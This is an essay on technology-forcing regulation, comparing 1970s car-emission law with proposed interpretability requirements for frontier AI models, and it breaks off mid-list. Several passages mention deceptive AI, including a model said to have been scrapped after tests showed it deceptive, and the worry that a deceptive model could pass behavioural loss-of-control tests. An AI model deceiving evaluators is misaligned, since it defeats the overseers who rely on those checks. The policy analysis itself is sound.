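# Technology-forcing regulation and interpretability requirements for AI models

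## What technology-forcing regulation is, and what an interpretability requirement would ask

Technology-forcing regulation sets a binding standard that existing technology cannot meet, usually with a deadline, so that firms will develop technology that can. The historian Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the United States Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous law of this kind in American history. It required carmakers to cut exhaust pollution to levels that no device of the time could reach. The law also covered power stations, and in 1976 a utility called Union Electric challenged it before the Supreme Court. The company objected that a state could shut a plant for missing a limit that no feasible, commercial technology could yet meet, but the Court let the law stand.

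The same approach could apply to artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer can build one without knowing how it works inside. Interpretability is research on explaining what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. An interpretability requirement would legally bar developers from deploying a model until they had shown a specified level of understanding of its internals. If legislators set that level above what current methods can deliver, the requirement would be technology-forcing, because developers would have to find or fund better methods before deploying their next model.

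### How California came to force technology

The older approach is technology-following regulation, where the government sets a standard only after someone has shown that devices can meet it at a reasonable cost. California tried this on cars in the early 1960s. According to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009), the state set an emission level but required controls on new cars only after regulators had certified two devices that met it. Before certifying a device, regulators also considered its price, its durability and the finances of its manufacturer. They required two devices to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly.

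The rule gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about working devices, because any carmaker that admitted to having one brought the mandate closer for itself and all the others.

In March 1964 the major carmakers told California that they could not meet its exhaust standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, so the standard took effect for 1966. In August the carmakers announced that they had engine modifications that were better than the add-on devices and would be ready for the 1966 model year. They never used any of the four devices. Many of the independent firms then left the business, complaining that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

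Miller and Solomon worked for an association of state air-quality agencies, so their account gives the regulators' side. The carmakers may simply have worked much faster once outsiders threatened to sell them parts. Either way, the date the industry gave in March was a poor guide to what it could do. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The parties settled that October, so no court ruled on the charge. The settlement barred the companies from exchanging unpublished technical information on pollution controls or filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards.

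California moved to technology-forcing after this experience, and Congress then largely gave up technology-following for cars in the 1970 Act. John Gardner, the federal health secretary, had told a congressional hearing in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Senator Edmund Muskie, who argued for the change, accepted that industry might be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

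Companies gain less by staying silent about what they can achieve when a limit is coming regardless of what they admit. American carmakers attacked California's strict 1990 standard as unrealistically expensive. In January 1995 Honda announced a petrol engine that met it at a reasonable cost, and rivals quickly said they would soon have one too. A Ford spokesperson said that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles that met the standard, and that they chose not to announce them until they had cleared every hurdle.

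### Performance standards and design standards

Rules also differ in what they specify. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method open, such as a limit on the grams of a pollutant that a car may emit per mile. A design standard specifies the device or method, such as a requirement that every car have a particular kind of filter. The 1970 limits were performance standards. Johnson, following the historian Lee Vinsel, points out that a performance standard has two parts, a criterion and a testing protocol. Engineers may use any design that meets the criterion when tested under the protocol.

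Performance and design standards can both force technology if they require more than firms can currently do. A performance standard does this when its limit is beyond what the best existing device can achieve. A design standard does it when the device it requires works only in a laboratory, costs too much, or breaks too often, so firms have to turn it into a product.

The line between the two can blur in practice. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new plants in some areas to use the "best available" technology, which names no device but in effect requires whichever one works best. Johnson credits these rules with the arrival, around 1980, of commercially viable scrubbers, which remove about 90 percent of the sulfur from a power station's flue gas. In 1990, California required that a tenth of the cars sold by 2000 emit nothing. This was formally a performance standard, but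 a limit of zero rules out every engine that burns fuel. Regulators later scaled the rule back, though Miller and Solomon credit it with advances in batteries and other components that helped bring hybrid cars to market.

### Why the inside of a model is hard to read

Engineers write the software that trains an AI model, but nobody writes the model itself. A modern model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

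A developer can print out every weight in a network and record every number it computes while answering a question, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent. The parts from which engineers assemble a network are also the wrong units for explaining what it does. Researchers have found that single neurons, the small units that make up the network, respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, larger components that pass information between different parts of a text, have the same problem, and some of what a network represents seems to be spread across several layers.

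A model may also not solve a problem as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model does well on a test made of anglers' photographs, and the flaw appears only when someone examines its method or tests it on a different kind of photograph, such as one of a fish in the sea. They also cite a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

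Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify a model's internal parts and the computations they perform. One route is to reverse-engineer the network, in three steps:

1. Break the network's activity into simpler parts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity as a combination of many candidate concepts, few of them active at once.
2. Form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact.
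3. Test the hypothesis, and go back to an earlier step if it fails.

The other route starts from a concept that researchers care about, such as whether a statement is true, and looks for something in the network that tracks it. The researchers may instead find a signal that accompanies the concept but plays no part in the model's decision. For reverse engineering, Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theory behind the first step among the field's open problems.

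Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. Because either ability is enough, partial understanding can meet this definition. Suppose researchers find an internal signal that rises whenever a user asks about explosives. They can monitor the signal while the model is in use and block the answer when it rises. This is useful, but the model may have a second route to the same answer that doesn't involve the signal, and the signal doesn't help predict whether the model will falsify an accounting entry.

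Complete understanding would mean knowing all of a model's mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do with any input and explain why. Researchers came close to that for the small network that does clock arithmetic, but a frontier model does many more things.

### Three strengths of requirement

A legislator who wanted developers to understand their models could ask for very different amounts of understanding.

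The mildest version is a **reporting rule**, which requires a developer to publish what interpretability work it did on a model, and what it found, before deploying it. Every developer could comply immediately, since one that had done no such work would only have to say so. A reporting rule therefore doesn't force anyone to develop new technology. Any pressure to do so would come from customers, journalists and rivals who read the reports. The rule barely counts as an interpretability requirement, because it doesn't require developers to understand their models at all.

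A **test rule** would permit deployment only after the developer, or an outside examiner, had passed a defined test of how well they understand the model. One candidate is the auditing game, in which investigators try to find a flaw that someone deliberately planted in a model. The rule would be technology-forcing, in the same sense as the exhaust limits of 1970, if the test were too hard for present methods. With an easier test, it would be technology-following, because it would confirm what good laboratories already do.

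Regulators in 1970 could measure what came out of a tailpipe, even if no carmaker could yet reduce it enough. But there is no agreed measure of how well someone understands a neural network, and how to check an explanation of one is itself a research problem. A rule that set a demanding test of understanding might have to force the invention of both a method for explaining networks and a way to measure whether it works.

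A **full-account rule** would require a complete mechanistic explanation of the model, which makes it the hardest version to meet. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress toward most of its goals. Most of those goals, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, require much less than a complete explanation. Their judgment is nearly two years old and AI changes quickly, but a complete explanation of a frontier model almost certainly remains beyond present methods.

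A test rule is a performance standard, because the developer may use any method that passes the test. Legislators could instead write a design standard, such as a requirement that developers train a sparse autoencoder on every layer of the model and publish the results. Inspectors could easily check compliance with that standard. But a developer could comply fully and still learn little, and the law would tie the industry to one tool in a field whose tools still rest on weak theory.

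### What the law requires in late 2026

No frontier AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires anyone to understand a model's internals before it is deployed. The three regimes come closest to such a requirement in different ways.

**The European Union.** According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that its "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to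 the most capable models, are acceptable.

So the code does contain a gate, but it concerns risk. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the EU's AI Office, and applies them with a safety margin. The code gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, including question sets, benchmarks, simulated attacks, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Most of these methods involve examining a model's behavior without looking at its internal workings.

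The code does address model internals indirectly. It lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk that developers must take into account when they identify a model's risks. It also requires the safety margin to allow for the limits of the developer's assessments. A regulator could argue from these two provisions that a developer who understands little about a model should leave a wider margin. Even that reading would not require the developer to understand the model well.

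The code also commits signatories to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Its preamble adds that the code should encourage developers to advance that forefront. This resembles the "best available" rule for power stations more than the exhaust limits for cars. The duty rises when somebody demonstrates a better method, and until then nobody has to invent one. California's old problem could return in a milder form, because a developer that publishes a better way of inspecting models may raise the bar for itself. (It would also raise the bar for its rivals, which might be reason enough to publish.)

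The EU could enforce a stricter condition if it adopted one. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

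California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys such a model. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework describing how they manage that risk. None of these duties requires a developer to examine a model's internals or to report whether it did.

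**New York.** The governor signed an overhaul of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the overhaul takes effect on January 1, 2027 and brings the law close to California's. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. An interpretability requirement would need a bar of this form. But the statement covers the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, so a company could file it without knowing anything about how its model works.

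Both state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would not release a model before the model passed some interpretability test, that promise would become enforceable. In New York, a breach can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. However, the developer could remove the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

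The federal government has shown no interest in an interpretability mandate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for investment in interpretability, but CSIS notes that few details have emerged on how the administration will carry this out. The administration also wants to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and DWT warns that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets.

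### A condition that nobody can meet

An interpretability requirement would thus be new law in all three places. A reporting rule would add a little to the reports that developers already publish. A full-account rule, or a hard enough test rule, would prevent every developer from deploying a new frontier model as soon as it took effect.

How much an interpretability requirement would stop depends on how it defines "deploy". California and New York define it as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If the requirement used that definition, developers could keep training new models and using them in-house, but the public would get no new frontier models and developers would earn nothing from selling them.

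A condition that nobody can meet therefore pauses releases until someone can meet it. Suppose the necessary methods are fifteen years away at the present pace of research. If the condition doesn't speed up the research, legislators have in effect banned new frontier models for fifteen years, and they should defend the law as a ban. If it attracts enough money and talent to produce the methods in four years, the law is closer to what Congress attempted with cars in 1970.

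## The case for requiring understanding before the methods exist

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wants AI providers to have to show that a product meets set safety criteria before they can sell it, as providers of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines already do. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he wrote "If that's not possible, so be it," accepting a rule that nobody can yet meet.

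Russell expected such rules to make developers do more research on predicting and controlling their systems. That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he called this an "important side-effect", so it isn't his main reason for the rule. Even without new research, the rule would keep off the market any system that nobody could show to be safe. Someone who supports an interpretability requirement mainly because it would bring better methods sooner also has to show that it would do so.

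### Safety criteria and understanding

Russell's criteria are about safety, and he doesn't ask for interpretability as such. A model could pass an interpretability requirement and still fail a safety rule, for example if its developer understood it thoroughly and knew that it was dangerous.

Russell also admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only systems that threaten human survival. He instead proposed "red lines", which would require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He called these conditions necessary for safety but not sufficient.

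Developers might not turn to interpretability to meet such requirements. Russell's testimony recommends four lines of safety research, and none of them consists of working out what an existing network does. Most aim to build systems that engineers can reason about mathematically from the start. A rule like his could therefore push developers to abandon today's networks for designs that are easier to prove things about. An interpretability requirement might do the same, since a design that is easy to understand would readily meet it.

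Russell has kept to this position. In January 2026 he again proposed red lines in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), because general systems can do harm in too many ways for a law to list. That September Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Russell objected in the *Guardian*. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he compared the plan to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. He argued that if certifying an aircraft takes more than a year, the airline has to wait.

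He also wrote that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million per year, whereas some heads of AI companies put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Even spread over a century, a one-in-ten risk would be about one in a thousand per year, or 100,000 times his limit.

No developer could show by testing alone that it had met that limit. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100 million per year would therefore take some 300 million system-years without a failure. Running 300 million copies of a model for a year would not be enough, because the copies share the same flaws and don't fail independently. The developer would need an argument based on how the system works, so in practice Russell's limit does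 require a great deal of understanding. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

### Why crash tests work

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for requiring understanding. They say regulators can trust a crash test because a theory of cause and effect connects it to crashes that nobody has staged. The main American standard crashes cars at 35 miles per hour. A slower car decelerates less sharply when it hits something, and force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 should also protect them at 20. Drug trials also rely on theory. For example, pharmacologists know that the right dose depends on body weight, so they can choose trial patients whose results will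 apply to future patients of similar weight.

Nobody has such a theory for a neural network. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy to check that it refuses dangerous requests from children. The regulator writes a list of safe and dangerous requests, and the toy sorts them all correctly. But every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", and the toy has learned only to refuse requests with that word. It would still answer a child who asked for "instructions for building a bomb". A longer list might rule out this shortcut, but the regulator wouldn't know which others remained.

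The comparison with medicine is weaker than the one with cars. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. They could rely on trials because random sampling can support predictions without a causal theory as long as future cases resemble the sample, as later patients did. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drug regulation is imperfect, but reply that scientists can correct their theory when a drug does unexpected harm, while deep learning has no theory to correct.

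I think the difference is that people keep inventing new requests for a chatbot, and some deliberately search for ones that make it fail. So the case for requiring understanding is strong for a general-purpose model that anyone can question, but much weaker for a spam filter.

Barring major technical advances, Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight wherever a malfunction could do grave harm, and warning labels elsewhere. They don't conclude that the law should force anyone to produce the missing theory. A supporter of technology-forcing regulation can accept their whole diagnosis and still want the law to require that theory. The choice between these positions depends on whether research can produce it.

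Stanovsky and colleagues are doubtful. They point out that even proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. But that result covers networks in general, including those that are hardest to check. A developer could choose to build a network that is easier to check, though at present it has little commercial reason to.

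### How a rule could pay for research

Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, argues that containing catastrophic risks will require technical inventions beyond today's models, and that "regulation is required to create incentives for this research". He offers no data for this. The laws he discusses require only existing methods, so his claim supports regulation in general more than technology-forcing rules. The economic case for such rules needs several more steps of argument.

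A developer collects the revenue from a model, but if the model helps someone release a virus, most of the victims will be people with no connection to the company. The developer can't lose more than the company is worth, so it will spend less on understanding its models than the public would want.

Competition discourages AI companies from holding back a release until they have solved the problem of control. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell on what would happen to a chief executive who did so: "my company would be out of business". Russell calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none raced.

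In an invented example, two developers share a market worth $20 billion, and studying a model properly before release costs $2 billion. If only one developer releases immediately, it takes $18 billion of the market. If either releases an unstudied model, each developer estimates its own expected loss from a disaster at $5 billion. The table gives one developer's result in billions of dollars.

| | Rival studies first | Rival releases at once |
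|---|---|---|
| **Developer studies first** | 8 | −5 |
| **Developer releases at once** | 13 | 5 |

Each developer earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both do it and earn 5 each. They would have earned 8 each if both had studied their models first. A rule that bars unstudied models from the market removes the option of releasing immediately.

The result depends on how much of the danger the developers think they bear themselves. If each put its own expected loss at $1 billion, both would earn $9 billion by racing and $8 billion by studying, so they would oppose the rule, though the public might still need it. Russell's evidence suggests that at least some developers feel trapped in the race. He says Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop if everyone else does. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But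 we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he recalls an unnamed chief executive telling him that only government could end the race. But the executives gave up nothing by saying this, and carmakers in the 1960s allegedly used cooperation to do less about pollution.

Companies also have some room to act alone. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, although he now thinks more is needed. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a planned model in autumn 2026 after tests showed it was deceptive. So a developer can survive dropping one bad model, but waiting years for researchers to invent new methods would be a much greater setback.

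The hardest part of the plan is binding every rival. A country can apply its rule to foreign companies that sell there, as the United States did with imported cars. But AI models, unlike cars, can be downloaded, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it. In his 2023 testimony, Russell called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible" and suggested controlling the hardware instead, with chips that cannot run any program that lacks a proof of safety. In November 2026 he was still proposing a lock built into chips, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Others look to international law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, reports that Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked the council in September for a licensing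 system like the one for nuclear power.

If the rule does bind everyone, market access becomes a reward for complying. In the example, a developer that complied while its rival could not would have the whole $20 billion to itself. A one-in-four chance of that could justify spending up to $5 billion on the attempt, though the spending might not produce the needed discoveries.

The reward for complying shrinks if developers can keep selling their existing models, because they then gain only the extra revenue from a new one. The company already selling the best model might even prefer that nobody comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei's call for a slowdown by noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A market leader could do some interpretability research, report honestly that the standard was still out of reach, and keep its lead.

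Outside suppliers have no such lead to protect. A rule would give them customers, since a developer shut out of the market would pay well for a method that let it back in. Independent manufacturers upset the carmakers' timetable in 1964, and suppliers later did much of the work on the catalytic converter. Carvão describes a version of this for AI called "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a level of safety, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways of checking that developers achieve it. However, while the makers of exhaust devices could simply buy a car, an outside firm would need access to a model's internals, which only the developer can give.

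### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in 1991 that strict rules can make companies more inventive, and he developed the argument with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They held that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and have studied it for decades.

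The same year, Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies look for savings without being told to, so most would already have adopted cleaner production if it were cheaper. They also objected that Porter and van der Linde relied on hand-picked success stories.

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer separated the Porter hypothesis into versions that researchers could test. The weak version holds only that regulation leads to more innovation of the kind it calls for. The strong version adds that companies end up better off. The narrow version holds that performance standards encourage more innovation than design standards.

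The weak version has the best support. Jaffe and Palmer found that when American industries' costs of complying with environmental rules rose by 1 percent, their spending on research and development later rose by about 0.15 percent. But they found little sign that these industries obtained more patents. Paul Lanoie and colleagues, who surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven industrialized countries, reported in 2011 that stricter policy was associated with more environmental research, but that the gains from this research did not cover the cost of the rules.

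The case for an interpretability requirement needs only the weak version to be true. Supporters can concede that developers would lose money, since the benefit they seek is to the public. They sometimes add that understanding a model would help its developer build a better one. That may be so, but Palmer, Oates and Portney's reply applies here too, because a developer that expected such a gain would pursue it without a law.

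The patent result should worry supporters more. It suggests that rules can raise research spending without producing many more inventions, although patents are a crude measure and miss a lot of useful work. Companies could also already meet most of the rules in these studies at a price, so the studies are weak evidence about a standard that no existing method can meet. The 1970 exhaust limits are a closer test of such a standard.

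### If nobody can comply

Russell wants developers to meet his criteria. He told Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that someone who makes sure nuclear reactors don't explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy. But he would accept a halt if developers failed to meet the criteria. In his reply to Amodei, he argued that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after investors have put trillions of dollars into it.

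For other people, the halt is the goal. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a plan to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders combines the two aims. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

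These aims call for different laws. Gardels reports that Russell, in a podcast with Nils Gilman, said a turning point comes when the time left before people lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Russell said most people he talks to think this has already happened. Research shortens the time needed to learn control, while a halt extends the time left. A rule about deployment adds little time because developers can still train and use models in-house. Russell's greatest worry in September 2026 was AI that improves itself, which could happen entirely inside a laboratory. Someone who shares that worry should want a condition on development, as in the Casar and Sanders bill, and not only on sales.

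Legislators with different aims would also set the standard at different levels. One who wants developers to meet it has to choose a level they believe they can reach, because a company that sees no chance of complying has no reason to spend money trying. A legislator who mainly wants AI development to stop can set the standard as high as the danger seems to justify, and loses nothing if every developer gives up.

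## The case for disclosure, public funding or outside checks instead

Many people who want developers to understand their models don't want the law to require that understanding before deployment. Some think nobody could yet write such a law well. Others object to the requirement itself and would judge an AI system by how it performs in a particular job, as hospitals judge surgeons.

### Amodei's argument for waiting

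In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has weaknesses in its safeguards. He bet that researchers would have a reliable one within five to ten years. But he opposed making companies run such checkups at that stage, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

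He preferred two other government measures. One was to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were more careful. The other was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

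That might not be long enough by his own forecasts. He expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and a reliable checkup between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts held, the checkup would arrive at least three years after the AI. He also noted that partial progress helps, and Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

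Disclosure rules have had some political success. CSIS found that modest state laws that mirror industry practice have passed, while the most demanding bills have made little progress. Anthropic supported the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. However, California's law doesn't require developers to disclose how they use interpretability, the part of Amodei's proposal most likely to encourage research on it.

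### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave a fuller reason for having waited. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A law written then could have created a lot of low-value paperwork and missed the worst risks.

He says Anthropic had this problem several times with its own voluntary safety framework. When a company commits to a list of requirements for future models, he writes, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95 percent figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement. A company can rewrite such a list itself, but amending a law may take years.

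The right target for an interpretability requirement can change quickly. In his 2025 essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million concepts in one of its models. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had perhaps found 3 percent. A legislator who wanted to require developers to map a model's concepts would have had to decide what percentage was enough. Anthropic had already moved on to tracing "circuits", the chains of concepts that lead from a question to an answer.

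This objection is strongest against design standards, but legislators setting a performance standard would still have to choose the test, and they could choose badly.

### Binding tests and waiting periods

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten critical computer systems. He proposed regulating frontier models roughly the way the United States regulates aircraft. An outside examiner would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

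According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The measures in Amodei's essay do not include interpretability. An examiner could use it, but a developer could still pass without understanding anything about its model's internals.

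*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The government could also block training and in-house use, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), so the law would cover dangers inside the laboratory as well.

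Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend).

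None of the five principles is an interpretability requirement, although Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), his September essay named interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from extra time. He therefore wants to give researchers time to understand models without making developers wait until they do, since a 90-day waiting period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything.

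The time gained may also be short. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day rule by about two weeks. These are median estimates from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty. Both delays are far shorter than the five to ten years Amodei estimates for a reliable checkup, though AI may now be speeding up interpretability research too.

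### What happens when the evidence is missing

In 2025, Amodei objected mainly that the practice of examining models' internals was too undeveloped to mandate. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the June essay, describes the whole discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young", and the company now wants mandatory tests anyway. It evidently thinks a serious enough danger can justify imperfect rules, and a supporter of an interpretability requirement could make the same argument.

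An examiner can test whether a model can break into a computer by asking it to try, but there is no comparable test of whether people understand how the model works.

The two approaches also treat missing evidence differently. Under Amodei's June plan, the government may block a model if an assessment finds it too dangerous, so a developer benefits when examiners find nothing. An interpretability requirement keeps a model off the market until the developer produces evidence that it understands the model.

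This matters little for hacking, because examiners can test the skill directly, but it could matter a great deal for deception. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei compared looking for deceit in a model's outward behavior to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. If he is right, a deceptive model could pass outside tests for loss of control, and its developer could then release it under the June plan.

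Anthropic's commercial interests don't settle which approach is better. It would lose sales if an interpretability requirement stopped releases, but it might also be the first company to comply, because interpretability has been central to its work since it began.

### Public money for interpretability

Governments could instead pay for the research directly. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that industry may neglect high-risk research that brings no immediate commercial return. It recommends three kinds of federal support:

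- **Research funding.** Congress would fund interpretability through agencies such as DARPA, which pays for advanced defense research, and the National Science Foundation. They could use grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist if someone succeeds in making it.
- **Research agreements.** Agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would work together to find security weaknesses in models and repair them. This could give outside researchers some of the access to models that they lack.
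- **Government purchasing.** Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would favor systems that people understand better, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of the price.

The FAS memo gives no funding amounts, so readers can't use it to compare public funding with the investment that a mandate might attract. Some of its proposals also require a way to measure how well a system is understood. An agency can't favor the more interpretable of two systems unless it can rank them, and the organizers of a prize have to define what counts as winning. A grant committee doesn't need such a measure, because it can fund good researchers with promising ideas. FAS acknowledges that standard measures may be premature, and suggests that NIST, the federal standards agency, could start developing them.

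Public funding could also help with a problem in the "not yet" position. If a law takes effect only once a working method exists, developers have a reason to keep quiet about any method they find, the same reason carmakers had under California's early rules. Publicly funded researchers don't sell frontier models, so they would have good reason to announce a success. Their work could then bring the requirement into force, as independent manufacturers' work did in 1964.

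### Licensing a use instead of a model

Some critics would object to an interpretability requirement even if good methods existed. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about a model's internals can reveal failures that other tests miss, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for deployment.

Their first reason is that a model can be good at one task and poor at another that looks similar. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. The consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so the number is a poor guide to current systems. They argue more generally that a regulator should authorize each use separately, so that approving a model to draft letters would not also allow it to diagnose patients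 without a doctor.

Konrad and colleagues also argue that societies have long relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon can operate without anyone having a theory of her cognition. Medical authorities examine her knowledge, supervise her training, watch her results and can take away her license, and patients can sue her. Konrad and colleagues claim that institutions can make an opaque decision-maker safe enough to use, not that AI resembles a surgeon's mind.

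A transparent system can also be unfit for its job. Konrad and colleagues mention COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In one study, COMPAS did no better than a formula with two inputs. Anyone could understand such a formula completely, but a defendant would still need a way to challenge a wrong result.

Konrad and colleagues therefore propose six conditions for each use of an AI system:

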